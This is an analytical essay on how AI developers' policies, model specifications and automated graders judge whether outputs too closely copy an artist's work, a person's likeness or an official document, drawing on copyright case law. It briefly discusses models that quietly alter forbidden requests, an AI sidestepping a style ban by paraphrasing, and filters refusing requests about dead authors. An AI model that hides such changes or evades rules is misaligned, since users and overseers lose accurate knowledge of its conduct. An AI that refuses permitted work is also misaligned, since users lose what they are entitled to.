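# How AI policies and automated graders decide that an output is "too similar"

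## What a "too similar" rule has to decide

Companies that build generative AI models for text, pictures and speech publish rules about what the models may produce. Some of these rules forbid outputs that too closely resemble a song or drawing that belongs to somebody, a real person's face or voice, or the office of a public official. In image generators, software does most of the enforcement, usually before anyone has seen the picture. Developers borrow ideas for these rules from law, especially copyright law, but their rules may be looser or stricter than the law. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which apply to people who use ChatGPT and the company's other products, describe the company's rules as "no substitute for legal requirements".

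Suppose a user asks an image model for a girl on a night train in the style of a named living illustrator. The model returns a girl with her forehead against the window, drawn in thin ink lines and flat blue washes, with one lit lamp in a corner. The illustrator has never drawn this scene, but she has drawn a boy on a night ferry with a lamp in the same corner, and several hundred other pictures in the same ink and blues. Whether the new picture is too similar depends on what it is compared with, in which respect the two should differ, whose impression counts, how much resemblance is too much, and which circumstances excuse the resemblance or make it worse.

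### Five choices

The *reference* is the work, person or office that the output is compared with. Here it could be the ferry drawing or everything the illustrator has published, and the new picture may be far from the first but close to the second. In March 2025 the choice of reference affected which images ChatGPT users could make. OpenAI had just built an image generator into GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users were turning their photographs into scenes that resembled the films of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The generator's safety document, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), said that it would refuse attempts "to generate an image in the style of a living artist", a passage quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, OpenAI continued to block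 artists' names in prompts but allow the styles of studios, though ChatGPT sometimes blocked Ghibli requests anyway. Many viewers identify the Ghibli look with one man, the director Hayao Miyazaki. Under the rule as OpenAI explained it, ChatGPT would refuse a prompt with his name but accept one with his studio's name, even if both would produce the same picture.

The *dimension* is the feature a rule compares. The night-train picture shares its line and palette with the illustrator's work, part of its composition with the ferry drawing, and its subject with neither. The substantial similarity test in US copyright law counts only the protected expression that one work takes from another, but a developer's rule can count more or less than that. Blocking the illustrator's name avoids choosing a dimension. The block is a proxy rule, an easily checked test used in place of a judgment about similarity,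 and it errs in both directions. A user can still get the picture by describing the ink and the blues without the name. The block also stops any request that includes the name, even when the model would have drawn something no one would connect with the illustrator.

The rule also has to specify an *observer*. Another illustrator notices that the hatching runs the wrong way and that she would never have centred the figure. A customer in a bookshop sees one more picture by the same artist. Both reports are accurate, and a rule that doesn't name its observer gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

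The *threshold* is the degree of similarity at which an output counts as too similar. A threshold of eighty per cent means nothing until someone has decided what kind of similarity counts and who judges it. After that, the threshold mainly affects which kind of mistake is more common. A low threshold flags pictures of a night train merely for sharing a lamp and a dark window, which nearly all such pictures contain, while a high one lets through a redrawn ferry scene with the boy replaced by a girl. Measurement can't settle which of these errors a developer should prefer.

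*Context* can reverse a verdict based on the other four choices. The user may be the illustrator or have her consent. The picture may be a parody, be labelled as AI-made, or be meant for sale as a lost original. For example, under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, the model should decline to supply the lyrics of a song still in copyright (OpenAI, 2025). A separate rule lets it translate or summarise restricted material that the user has pasted in, such as the same lyrics, on the assumption that the user has the right to provide it. Most context is harder to observe than pasted text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, intent or later use of an output.

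### Where the choices stand, and who applies them

A developer records whatever choices it has made in several documents, which serve different purposes. A *specification* is its written account of how its model should behave; OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and its competitor Anthropic has a constitution. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour the company wants but not how training produces it. The Model Spec is written mainly for people, and it is partly a target. When OpenAI reorganised it around five values in October 2026, the company conceded that its models do not yet fully reflect it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Because of this gap, a model's refusal is weak evidence of what the specification requires.

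A *usage policy* sets rules for what people may do with the model, and people who break them can lose access. It can cover conduct that begins after the model has finished. For example, drawing the girl on the train may be unobjectionable, but selling prints of her under the illustrator's signature is fraud, and the model could not have predicted the sale when it drew her.

A *rubric* is much smaller, a short statement of what counts as compliance in one test case. (OpenAI also uses "decision rubric" for something different, the lists of considerations in its Model Spec.) *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts, each with its own rubric. In one, a developer has told a chatbot to answer only ever with a single haiku, and the user wants three to choose from. Under the rubric, only a response of one haiku complies. An *automated grader*, a model that reads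 an output and a rule and returns a score or verdict, then applies the rubric. Guo and Wolfe's grader gives a score from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or a 7 counts as compliant. That cutoff is a threshold in the sense above. A response that scores 5 fails, but it would pass if OpenAI had set the threshold one point lower.

Guo and Wolfe's released prompts cover text only. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a different series of checks for image requests in ChatGPT. A language model checks the request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, the monitor, inspects the text and any uploaded pictures that go into the generator, then the finished image before the user sees it. Any of these checks can stop the process. The document mentions human reviewers only in connection with biological misuse.

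The judges work from different evidence, and they often disagree. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, reports a test with prompts that OpenAI had designed to produce many kinds of forbidden images. An automated grader found that 685 of the 3,112 images broke policy. The check on the prompt caught 529 of these, and the check on the images caught 598. The prompt check alone caught 60 and, by subtraction, the image check alone caught 129, so the two disagreed on more than a quarter of the violating images. Some of that gap is error, but some comes from the difference in evidence. A filter that reads only the prompt has the illustrator's name but not the ink and the blues, and a filter that checks only the finished picture has the reverse.

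The generating model can also turn a forbidden request into a safe one without visibly refusing. In the same tests, a mode that reasons before it draws produced violating images in 6.7 per cent of attempts, against 22.0 per cent in the ordinary mode, because OpenAI had trained the reasoning mode to make such changes. For the night train request, the model might draw a girl in a generic ink style, and the user might never learn that the request had been changed. Neither system card mentions artists' styles, so it is unclear from them whether any of these checks still covers an illustrator's style.

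### Vague rules, underdetermined rules and noisy graders

Two judges may disagree about the night-train picture because the rule's boundary is vague, because nobody made a choice that the rule requires, or because of the judges themselves. Each cause has a different remedy, so it matters which one applies.

A *vague* rule has clear cases on both sides and unclear cases in between. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), using the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates and toy cars are debatable. Hart called the settled cases the core of the word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. He held that people cannot decide a case in the penumbra by deduction from the rule and must consider what the rule is for.

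Suppose a developer has made all five choices in the illustrator's case, and the resulting rule bans any picture made without her consent whose composition an ordinary buyer would take for a copy of one of her published drawings. A tracing of the ferry scene clearly breaks this rule, and a picture of a girl on a sunny beach clearly doesn't. The girl on the train, with the lamp in the same corner, is a borderline case, and two sensible reviewers may disagree about it while agreeing that it is close. It is normal for a rule to leave some cases like this. OpenAI wants readers of the Model Spec to be able to recognise when an answer is clearly inside or outside the lines, and allows for judgment calls at the margins.

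Worked examples can reduce the number of cases a rule leaves unclear if they are drawn from those cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version have overdetermined answers, so neither model nor reader can learn from them what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, those examples only add to the clear cases and leave as many unclear ones as before.

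A rule is *underdetermined* when careful readers can apply it to the same facts without error and still reach different verdicts, because one of the five choices was never made. The October 2025 Model Spec contains an example. Its rule on creators is one sentence, which requires the model to respect "creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful. Two examples follow, the song lyrics and a paywalled news article, and neither involves a picture or a style. One reader takes the reference to be the illustrator's individual works, finds no drawing that the night train copies, and passes it. Another thinks respect for creators also covers the style an illustrator makes a living from, and fails it. Neither has misread the sentence, and both can be quite certain of their verdicts, which is a sign that the problem is not vagueness. They will keep disagreeing,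 however many more pictures they see, until someone decides what the reference is.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in general terms, listing ambiguities "where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior" among the regular causes of revisions. It has also moved towards letting the model fill gaps. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's October 2026 announcement, asks for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions do not explicitly address. A model using such judgment will reach a verdict on the night train, but it will make the missing choice without saying so, and two capable models may choose differently. This fits what OpenAI wrote in March 2026, that intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make where values are at stake.

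*Grader noise* is disagreement that comes from error or random variation rather than from the rule. For example, a grader might pass a picture once and fail it the next time, or a tired reviewer might overlook the lamp. Repeated grading helps reduce the random part. Guo and Wolfe draw five scores for each response and keep the median, and the grader in the Images 2.0 tests gave its verdict by consensus of ten judgements. But repetition doesn't settle a choice that the rule leaves open. A grader that always assumes the reference is a single drawing will return the same verdict ten times out of ten, which will make the rule look clearer than it is. Agreement statistics such as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects the agreement among several raters for chance, do not by themselves separate the causes of disagreement, since each cause can lower the figure.

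Even a careful review procedure can have no category for cases where the specification permits both verdicts. To check their rubrics, Guo and Wolfe compared the grader's verdicts with human labels on sample responses and reviewed each mismatch by hand to decide whether the rubric, the grader's reading of it, or the human label was wrong. If the specification permits both verdicts, a reviewer who has to pick one of these three will correct a rubric, a grader or a label that was not wrong.

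### Three boundaries

Rules about resemblance cluster around three boundaries, and the five choices are hard in different places at each.

The night train case falls on the boundary between *style and copying*. The reference may be one work or all of an artist's work. The main disagreement is over the dimension, meaning whether drawing style counts at all or only the particular things someone drew in that style.

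If the image shows the illustrator herself in the train window, the boundary that applies is the one for *real people*. The reference is then her likeness, meaning the features, including face and voice, by which others can recognise her, rather than her drawings. The difficult choice is which observer to use, because her sister would recognise her from a half-turned profile and a stranger would not. Consent also matters more here. Both of OpenAI's 2026 system cards name more convincing deepfakes, fabricated images of real people or events that pass for genuine, as the main new danger of more realistic image models.

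The third boundary concerns *officials*. Instead of a picture, the output might be a fake transport police notice that orders passengers to pay a fine through a link and is signed by an inspector who does not exist. The notice need not reproduce any protected work, and it shows no living person's face. Its reference is an office, and the dimension of similarity is claimed authority. In a related example in the 2025 Model Spec, a user wants to replicate a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline, and the example does not depend on how good the copy would be. A crude imitation of a police notice may also be enough to deceive, because the relevant observer is a passenger in a hurry. The same text would deceive nobody under the heading "training example: spot the fraud".

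## How model specifications and usage policies word the limit

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI put its one-sentence rule, to respect creators and their rights while trying to be helpful, at the root level, the highest of five levels of authority. Neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch it off. The ban on detailed instructions for making chemical weapons has the same rank, but OpenAI gives some indication of what counts as too detailed by using the example of a methamphetamine recipe with precise quantities, temperatures or durations. It gives no such explanation for the creators rule, only the examples of the song lyrics and the paywalled article.

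### The creators rule and its examples

In the lyrics example, the approved reply declines to give the "full lyrics" and offers an analysis of the song's themes. The disapproved reply starts on the first verse and trails off into an ellipsis. Reciting the whole song clearly breaks the rule, but the example doesn't settle whether the model may give one verse, or two lines for a school essay. A grader who focuses on the word "full" would allow a single verse, while one who focuses on the disapproved reply would reject it, because that reply gets no further than the first verse.

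In OpenAI's paywall example, a user links to a 2020 news article about COVID, and the model declines to bypass the paywall. The refusal concerns access, not resemblance. It is unclear whether the model may retell the article in its own words, and OpenAI gives no disapproved reply to show where a retelling would become unacceptable.

Both examples concern whether to provide a single existing text. Neither involves a near-copy, such as the same lyrics with every tenth word changed, or an imitation of style, such as a new song that any fan would attribute to the same writer. In those cases the answer depends on who is judging, whereas everyone who checks a verse against a lyric sheet will get the same answer. The examples therefore make it easy to overlook that no observer is specified.

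The sentence's wording gives some support to both readings of the reference. Copyright attaches to particular works, which favours the ferry drawing. But OpenAI lists creators and their work separately from their rights, and if each item adds something, respect goes further than the law does. The whole list could also be an emphatic way of saying copyright.

Of these choices, OpenAI has partly made only the one about context, and it did so outside the sentence that states the rule. The creators rule appears under the heading "Restricted content", whose introduction allows an exception only for material the user supplies and rules out any others, such as informational or historical purposes. (The Model Spec treats gore more leniently, since the model may describe it in scientific, historical, news or artistic contexts.) Taken literally, this makes no exception for quoting a song to criticise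 or parody it, which US copyright law often permits as fair use. But a critic who quotes two lines may not be disrespecting the songwriter, so a reader can interpret "respect" to allow the same contexts that the introduction excludes.

The document's preamble doesn't resolve these ambiguities either, although OpenAI wrote in its March 2026 essay on the Model Spec that it should help. The preamble's three goals are to empower users and developers, prevent serious harm, and protect the company from legal and reputational harm. Drawing the night-train picture would serve the first goal, but refusing would serve the third. OpenAI warns that the public version may not include every detail, so it may have settled the matter internally, and its graders could be applying a fuller rule than the published one.

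### Material the user supplies

OpenAI's exception for supplied material covers translating, summarising, paraphrasing, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar. The output may contain only what comes from the input, and the model may not reconstruct missing parts. For example, the model may translate a whole song that a user pastes in, but may not complete a song from its first verse. Giving a title or a link does not count as supplying the material.

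Whether this exception covers copyright is open to interpretation, because OpenAI's two examples are translating a question about cannabis into German and turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet. The introduction to restricted content lists dangerous information and sensitive personal data as examples, but not songs or pictures. OpenAI's reason for the exception also fits copyright poorly. It argues that someone who already has the content gains little new capacity for harm from a transformed version. That is plausible for the cannabis question, but copyright normally reserves the right to translate a novel to its author or publisher, even when the user owns a copy.

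Even so, the exception probably covers copyrighted text, because it applies to restricted content in general and the creators rule is listed under that heading. OpenAI also assumes, based on its Terms of Use, that the user has the right to provide the material, which would be an odd assumption if the exception didn't cover things people need permission to use. The exception overrides only the rules on restricted and sensitive content, so if the creators rule fell outside those groups, the model would have to refuse to translate the song.

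The creators rule counts closeness to an existing work against an output. On this reading, the exception instead requires closeness to the supplied text, so a translation that adds a new verse is less safe than one that adds nothing. Graders need to see the whole conversation as well as the output, because a grader who sees only the German lyrics will probably fail them, when the pasted original shows that they should pass.

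OpenAI's rule is harder to apply to pictures. A user might upload the ferry drawing and ask for a girl in place of the boy. The lamp and the composition come from the user's own input, and the girl is harmless, so the request arguably meets the conditions. But the tasks OpenAI lists are for text, and many people would call the result a copy. If the user has no right to the drawing, OpenAI relies on measures outside the model, such as blocking specific requests or responding to reports of unauthorised content. This makes sense because a model has little information about ownership, but it means that a grader can correctly pass an output that infringes somebody's rights.

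### What later versions changed

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed its top level of authority "root" in September 2025 and placed it above the system level. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates deal mostly with teenagers, with some clarifications and small edits. They list no change to the treatment of creators or supplied text.

The version of 29 October 2026 was a larger reorganisation. As Constantin reports, OpenAI dropped most of its style rules, but these governed how the model itself writes and did not cover imitating artists. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend, and reports that the value of care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Both additions could affect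 the night-train case. A remembered conversation might indicate that the user is the illustrator. If illustrators accept influence but condemn tracing, a model following their norms would have a reason to compare compositions and ignore similarities in the ink work.

Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old and found them similar in practice, with the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. He noticed that the account of what the root level is for now emphasises preventing physical harm less, and private information and violations of applicable law more. If the creators rule has kept its rank, this change supports reading it as a rule about copyright. The revisions don't make any of the five choices for creative works, and the wording of the October 2025 sentence may have changed in the reorganisation.

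### What each kind of wording lets a grader check

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on how to write such rules. One way to compare different wordings is to ask what a grader could verify under each and what mistakes would follow.

"Respect" is an *open standard*, meaning that it names a value and leaves whoever is judging to apply it. A grader can verify that a reply contains two lines of a song, but has to decide for itself whether quoting them is disrespectful. It can be too strict or too lenient, and two graders may make opposite errors about the same picture. OpenAI provides the main argument against relying on such wording. It wrote that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate what the model should refuse, and the model would make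 all those decisions. The same is true of a rule that only requires respect. One advantage of an open standard is that it can cover a kind of copying that nobody had thought of when the rule was written.

If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue while OpenAI's Model Spec sets rules of action, the constitution probably relies more on open standards. An appeal to character may help the model behave well in unfamiliar cases. It helps a grader less, because knowing what a considerate artist would do with the night-train request doesn't settle which drawings to compare the output with.

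A *proxy rule* is much easier to check. In *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, Keverenge (2026) reports that in July 2026 ChatGPT began to refuse requests for the "exact style" of well-known authors. An audit she cites found that it refused for living writers such as Amy Tan and Stephen King but complied for Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway. A grader could apply such a rule with a list of names and dates of death. The October 2025 creators rule mentions neither style nor whether the author is alive, so the refusals rest either on an interpretation of "respect" or on a rule outside the published sentence. OpenAI's 2025 rule against images in the style of a living artist is a similar proxy.

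The check makes predictable mistakes. Asked to rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey* in King's style, ChatGPT declined to imitate him directly but offered his hallmarks, including conversational narration and creeping dread. A reader might find the result very close to King, but it would pass. *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (Moon, 2026) reports refusals for dead authors too, which suggests that the filter caught more than its apparent purpose required. Under the October 2026 Model Spec, by Mowshowitz's account, the model should also not get around a prohibition by delegation or indirect action. If ChatGPT replaces the illustrator's name with a description of her ink and blues before passing the request to an image generator, it has found a safe alternative if the prohibition was about the name, but evaded the rule if it was about the look.

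Companies also differ on whether to have such a rule. Keverenge reports that in the audit, Google's Gemini wrote in named authors' styles without restriction. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied but added disclaimers or warnings, while Perplexity refused for both living and dead authors. These results show only how the products behaved in one month, not how any policy is worded, but they make it unlikely that the companies share an unwritten understanding of where imitation becomes excessive.

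A *number* would remove much of the discretion. OpenAI's creators rule doesn't include one, but suppose a developer allowed at most twenty consecutive words from any protected text. Software could check this wherever it had the original for comparison, and every grader would get the same count. The limit would allow a complete short poem or a chapter paraphrased sentence by sentence, but it would stop a scholar who needs to quote a paragraph. The developer would also have to say whether the limit applied to each reply or to a whole conversation, since a user could otherwise collect a song twenty words at a time. A word limit has no obvious counterpart for the night-train picture, because there is no natural unit for measuring how much of the ferry drawing is in it.

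A *list* works well for the items on it. With unlisted acts, a grader can err by passing them if the list is of prohibitions, or by failing them if it is of permissions. The risk is smaller with OpenAI's list of permitted transformations, because its tasks are worded as examples. A strict grader could still fail a model for turning a pasted short story into a stage play, because that task is unlisted, even though it resembles paraphrasing. The Model Spec's decision rubrics are also lists. Under the one on side effects, the model is to weigh factors such as whether an action is reversible and proportionate to its purpose. A grader can check whether the model considered each factor, but can't derive from the list how much weight each deserves. The October 2025 rule on creators has no such list.

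*Paired good and bad examples* can show where a limit lies without defining it, if the two cases differ in only one respect. OpenAI does this well elsewhere in the October 2025 document. One user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb to obtain enough explosives, and the model should refuse. Another asks only for the volume of a spherical bomb with the same radius, and the model should calculate it. The geometry is identical, so a reader learns that the stated intention makes the difference. An equivalent pair for creators might compare a picture that shares only the illustrator's ink and palette with one that also repeats her composition.

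Examples can also teach a bias when all the mistakes they show are of one kind. In its privacy rule, OpenAI marks it as a violation to give out too much, such as employees' home addresses, and also to refuse to give a mayor's public office number. The only disapproved reply in the creators rule is the recited song, so a grader that learned the rule from its examples would tend to treat refusal as safe and fail harmless quotations. The rule's phrase about helpfulness favors answering, but no example shows how to apply it.

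The last device is *deference to law*. OpenAI uses it when it refers to intellectual property rights and to songs outside the public domain, and when its Terms of Use forbid violating other people's rights. The law also still applies alongside its usage policies. A grader can sometimes check a legal fact, such as when a songwriter died. But copyright terms vary between countries, so the same song may be in the public domain in one and protected in another. A grader reading a conversation may not know which country's law applies.

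Deferring to the law on near-copies also leaves the grader with a judgment to make, because courts decide substantial similarity case by case, usually with more evidence than a prompt and an output. Deferring to the law gives a clearer answer on style. Keverenge notes that US copyright law generally protects specific expression but not abstract writing styles. A rule that went no further than that law would probably allow the night-train picture unless the picture took too much from the ferry drawing. An illustrator who regards her style as her livelihood would see that as a gap in the rule, but a developer who meant only to follow the law would consider it correct.

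### The wordings against the five choices

In the table, "blank" means the wording leaves the choice to whoever applies it. The last row records ChatGPT's reported behaviour in July 2026 because the published creators rule does not mention style.

| Wording | Reference | Dimension | Observer | Threshold | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, October 2025: creators rule | Creators and their work; one work or all of them is blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | No exception except for supplied material |
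| Its lyrics example | One song | Wording | Blank, but exact copying hardly needs one | The full song fails; a part is blank | The song is still in copyright |
| Its paywall example | One article | Blank; the issue is access | Blank | Blank | The article is behind a paywall |
| Model Spec, October 2025: transformation exception | The user's own input | Content; its use for pictures is unclear | Blank | Nothing disallowed beyond the input | The user supplied it; the model assumes permission |
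| OpenAI's Terms of Use, as the Model Spec describes them | Other people's rights | Left to law | Left to law | Left to law | Left to law |
| OpenAI's 2025 image rule | A living artist | Style | Blank | Blank | The artist is alive |
| ChatGPT's refusals on authors, July 2026 | A named author | Style or voice | Blank | "Exact" style, undefined | Living authors in Keverenge's account; dead ones too in Moon's |

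## Where style ends and copying begins

US copyright law gives authors control over the particular expression in their works and leaves the ideas free for anyone to use. This is meant to reward authors while letting other people treat the same subject. Developers who defer to the law in their rules adopt this distinction but often oversimplify it by saying that nobody can copyright a style. The Copyright Act excludes ideas, concepts and methods from protection but doesn't mention style, and judges have treated style sometimes as expression and sometimes as an idea.

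### Levels of abstraction

In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of where an idea stops and expression starts. Nichols, who wrote the play *Abie's Irish Rose*, had sued Universal over its film *The Cohens and the Kellys*. In both stories a Jewish father and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry and have children, and the families make peace. Hand reasoned that copyright can't protect only the exact text, because a plagiarist could then escape by making trivial changes. But if it protects more than the text, a court has to decide how much more. He imagined a series of descriptions of the same play, each leaving out more of what happens, until only the theme or the title remains. At some point the description becomes so general that the playwright no longer owns what it describes. Hand thought nobody could ever fix that point, but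 that judges had to draw a line anyway.

The illustrator's ferry drawing can be described in a series like this too. A full description includes the boy, the ferry, the position of the lamp and every line of hatching. A more general one is a child by a dark window with one lamp in a certain corner, and a very general one is a child travelling at night. The night-train picture fits the last two descriptions. Anyone is surely free to draw a child travelling at night, so the dispute is about the middle description.

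Hand decided that the film had taken only the general pattern. The fathers in the play fight over religion and are reconciled by pride in their grandchildren. In the film, religion never comes up, and the fathers make peace after an honest confession about an inheritance. Hand treated characters in the same way, reasoning that copyright covers less of a character when the author has developed it less. If *Twelfth Night* were in copyright, a close imitation of the steward Malvolio might infringe, but anyone could write about a vain steward who falls for his mistress.

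The playwright had also charted the emotions that characters in the two works shared, such as love and anger. Hand dismissed the chart because words that general fit quite different people. An automated grader that fails the night train picture because both pictures are "quiet" and "melancholy" makes the same mistake as the playwright. Hand preferred to rely on a spectator's impressions, and hoped that courts would exclude expert witnesses from such cases entirely.

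### Who compares, and what they compare

Later courts gave experts a limited role. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a songwriter's suit against Cole Porter, the federal appeals court in New York divided the inquiry into two stages, as *Elements of Style* (Sobel, 2024) explains. The court first considers whether the defendant copied from the plaintiff at all, and experts may help by analysing the works. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so plaintiffs usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are alike. The court then considers, without expert opinion, whether the defendant took too much of what pleases an ordinary audience in the original.

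A rule based only on outputs omits the first stage of the legal test, which is establishing that copying took place. In law, an artist who arrives at the same picture independently has copied nothing. A grader comparing the night train with the ferry drawing usually has no information about whether the drawing was in the training data, so its verdict depends only on the resemblance. A developer's rule can therefore be stricter in this respect than the law it draws on.

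The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, arranged its stages differently. In *Sid & Marty Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977), the makers of the children's programme *H.R. Pufnstuf* sued over Mayor McCheese, a character in McDonald's advertising. Under the court's *extrinsic* test, a judge or jury compares the ideas of two works by listing features such as subject, setting and materials, with help from experts if necessary. Under its *intrinsic* test, they compare how the works express those ideas, judging as an ordinary reasonable person would and without experts. The two characters' clothes and colours differed, but the court upheld the verdict against McDonald's because the advertisements had captured the programme's "total concept and feel".

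Over the next decade, judges moved more and more features into the extrinsic test, and in 1990 the Ninth Circuit redefined it as an objective comparison of expression. The court now filters out whatever copyright doesn't protect and compares the rest. Hong's *Top Gun and all that jazz* describes a January 2026 decision in which the Ninth Circuit applied this filtering strictly at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case without a trial. A plaintiff must also satisfy the intrinsic test, which the court has kept despite calling it "virtually devoid of analysis" in 1990.

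The two tests can give opposite results, as they did in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*. The tattoo artist Kat Von D had traced Jeffrey Sedlik's photograph of the jazz musician Miles Davis to make a stencil, then tattooed the portrait on a friend's arm. Her shop advertised the tattoo as "100% exactly the same as the reference". She had left out the black background and added shading and a sense of movement in the hair. Jurors examined the arm in court and found that the tattoo wasn't substantially similar to the photograph. In January 2026, three appeal judges let the verdict stand because they were unwilling to second-guess an ordinary observer's impression. Two of them said they would have found infringement if they had been free to.

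Other tattoo artists told the court that the only differences they saw between the works came from the change of medium, while lay observers found the works different. In the night-train case, the fellow illustrator notices the wrong hatching but the bookshop customer doesn't. A developer therefore can't assume that expert reviewers will be consistently stricter or more lenient than ordinary ones.

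Judge Wardlaw proposed dropping the intrinsic test. Her objections also apply to a grader told to judge "overall feel". A work's feel may come from elements nobody owns, and observers may almost never find the same feel in works from different media. Judge Johnstone added that his court had never reversed a jury's finding of no infringement under the intrinsic test, so a mistaken finding is very hard to correct.

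Filtering out unprotectable elements can miss originality in how they are combined, which is why the Ninth Circuit began looking at the whole work. In a 1970 case about greeting cards, nearly every element the defendant had copied was free for anyone to use by itself, but the court held that the combination was original. Sobel similarly argues that dissecting a picture's style tends to leave only unprotectable techniques, even when their combined effect is expressive. A grader that scores line, palette and composition separately could pass a picture that takes all three from the same drawing.

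PetaPixel's *Rare Full Court Rehearing Granted in Copyright Case* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit agreed on 9 June 2026 to rehear the case before a larger panel. Law360's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg, et al* notes that the order also vacated the January ruling. The rehearing is scheduled for the end of September, according to Law, disrupted's *Major Change in Copyright Law?*. A developer that copied the intrinsic test into its rules would be adopting a test that the Ninth Circuit is reconsidering.

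### The view from Ninth Avenue

The court explicitly considered style in *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1987). In March 1976, *The New Yorker* published a cover by Saul Steinberg mocking New Yorkers' view of the world. A few blocks of Manhattan fill the lower half in detail. Beyond the Hudson River, the rest of the United States is a small, nearly empty strip, followed by the Pacific and three flat shapes for China, Japan and Russia. Columbia later advertised its film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that looks east instead of west. Three characters from the film stand in front of a few detailed blocks of New York, and beyond the Atlantic are London, Paris, Rome and a cluster of Russian buildings.

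Everyone accepted that Columbia could use the idea of a map drawn from a self-centred point of view. Steinberg conceded that other people had published similar posters of other places, and Judge Stanton saw no evidence that those infringed. He ruled against Columbia because its poster also copied how Steinberg had carried out the idea. Both pictures look straight down a wide two-way cross street, an unusual choice because most cross streets in New York are one-way. Both have a thin band of blue wash for the sky and a red band for the horizon, and Columbia's poster repeats the errors in Steinberg's shadows. Steinberg had invented his buildings, so Columbia couldn't explain the matching windows and ornaments by saying that both artists had drawn the same street.

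Columbia's art director had hung the Steinberg poster in his office and told the artist he hired to use it, so the court had little doubt about copying and could concentrate on whether Columbia had taken too much. Columbia argued that only a small part of its poster was similar, and that any picture of New York would contain water towers, cars and pedestrians. Judge Stanton answered that Steinberg objected to how Columbia had drawn these things. He also rejected Columbia's parody defence, because Columbia's poster made no joke about Steinberg's picture and only borrowed from it to sell a film.

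Stanton called style "one ingredient of 'expression'" and counted the whimsical, sketchy drawing and the spiky lettering in Steinberg's favour. But he found the strongest similarity in the city blocks, and in a footnote he cited an earlier decision that an artist may use another's subject and style as long as they don't substantially copy the specific expression. The ruling supports counting style together with composition and detail, but gives much less support to a claim based on style alone. Stanton never said how he would have ruled if Columbia had drawn an entirely different view in Steinberg's style.

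Sobel separates three meanings of style: a genre, one artist's manner, and the features of a single work. He agrees that nobody owns a genre, and cites a Michigan court that refused to let a plaintiff own the anime style. But he argues that an artist's manner consists of many expressive choices which copyright may protect in combination, and that courts sometimes find protectable expression across several works. He presents this as a description of what courts already do, and takes no position on whether they should. Other decisions are less favourable to artists. One he cites, about a writer, held that a similar writing style can add to an overall resemblance but is not protected by itself.

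Under these authorities, a night-train picture that shares only the ink and the blues with the illustrator's work is probably lawful. If it also shares the lamp, the corner and the arrangement of the figure, her case is stronger, and the matching ink counts as further evidence. A grader that scored style and composition separately and failed a picture only on composition would miss that the same stylistic resemblance matters more when the composition also matches.

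### The living-artist rule as a proxy

OpenAI avoids all this analysis for living artists by refusing requests for images in their style. In the March 2025 system card for GPT-4o's image generator, the company acknowledged that the generator's ability to imitate named artists had raised concerns in the creative community, eWeek reports. OpenAI had described the same refusal in 2023 for DALL-E 3, an earlier image model.

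The Studio Ghibli pictures were the first public test of the rule in the new generator, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used one as his profile picture. The exception for studios was deliberate, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted to make room for creative fan work. eWeek's headline that OpenAI had halted the trend therefore overstated what happened.

The studio would have a weak copyright case against most of these pictures. The user's photograph supplied the people, the poses and the layout, so the result shared a drawing style with the studio's films but probably no particular scene. The Decoder also mentions a popular *Lord of the Rings* trailer in the Ghibli style. If the trailer follows the film's scenes, it most closely resembles *The Lord of the Rings*, and a rule about drawing style doesn't address that resemblance.

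The exception for studios is hard to defend when the public identifies a studio with one living director, as it does Ghibli with Hayao Miyazaki. If OpenAI wants to protect artists' feelings about imitation, the exception leaves out Miyazaki, who in 2016 called AI-generated artwork "creepy" and said he would never wish to use the technology in his work. If the purpose is to protect incomes, studios also employ living artists, who may lose work to imitations just as independent illustrators do. A better argument for the exception is that a studio's look is usually the work of many people, which makes it more like a genre, but this argument is weaker when the look follows one person's drawings.

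Another fault of rules about living artists is that copyright usually outlasts the artist. Steinberg died in 1999, but his 1976 cover is still in copyright. A request for a view of Chicago "in the style of Saul Steinberg" passes a rule about living artists, even though his style counted against Columbia in court. The date of an artist's death affects how long copyright lasts in many countries, but protection normally continues for decades afterwards. A rule meant to follow copyright would use the date protection ends. The living-artist rule makes more sense as protection for people who can still lose commissions.

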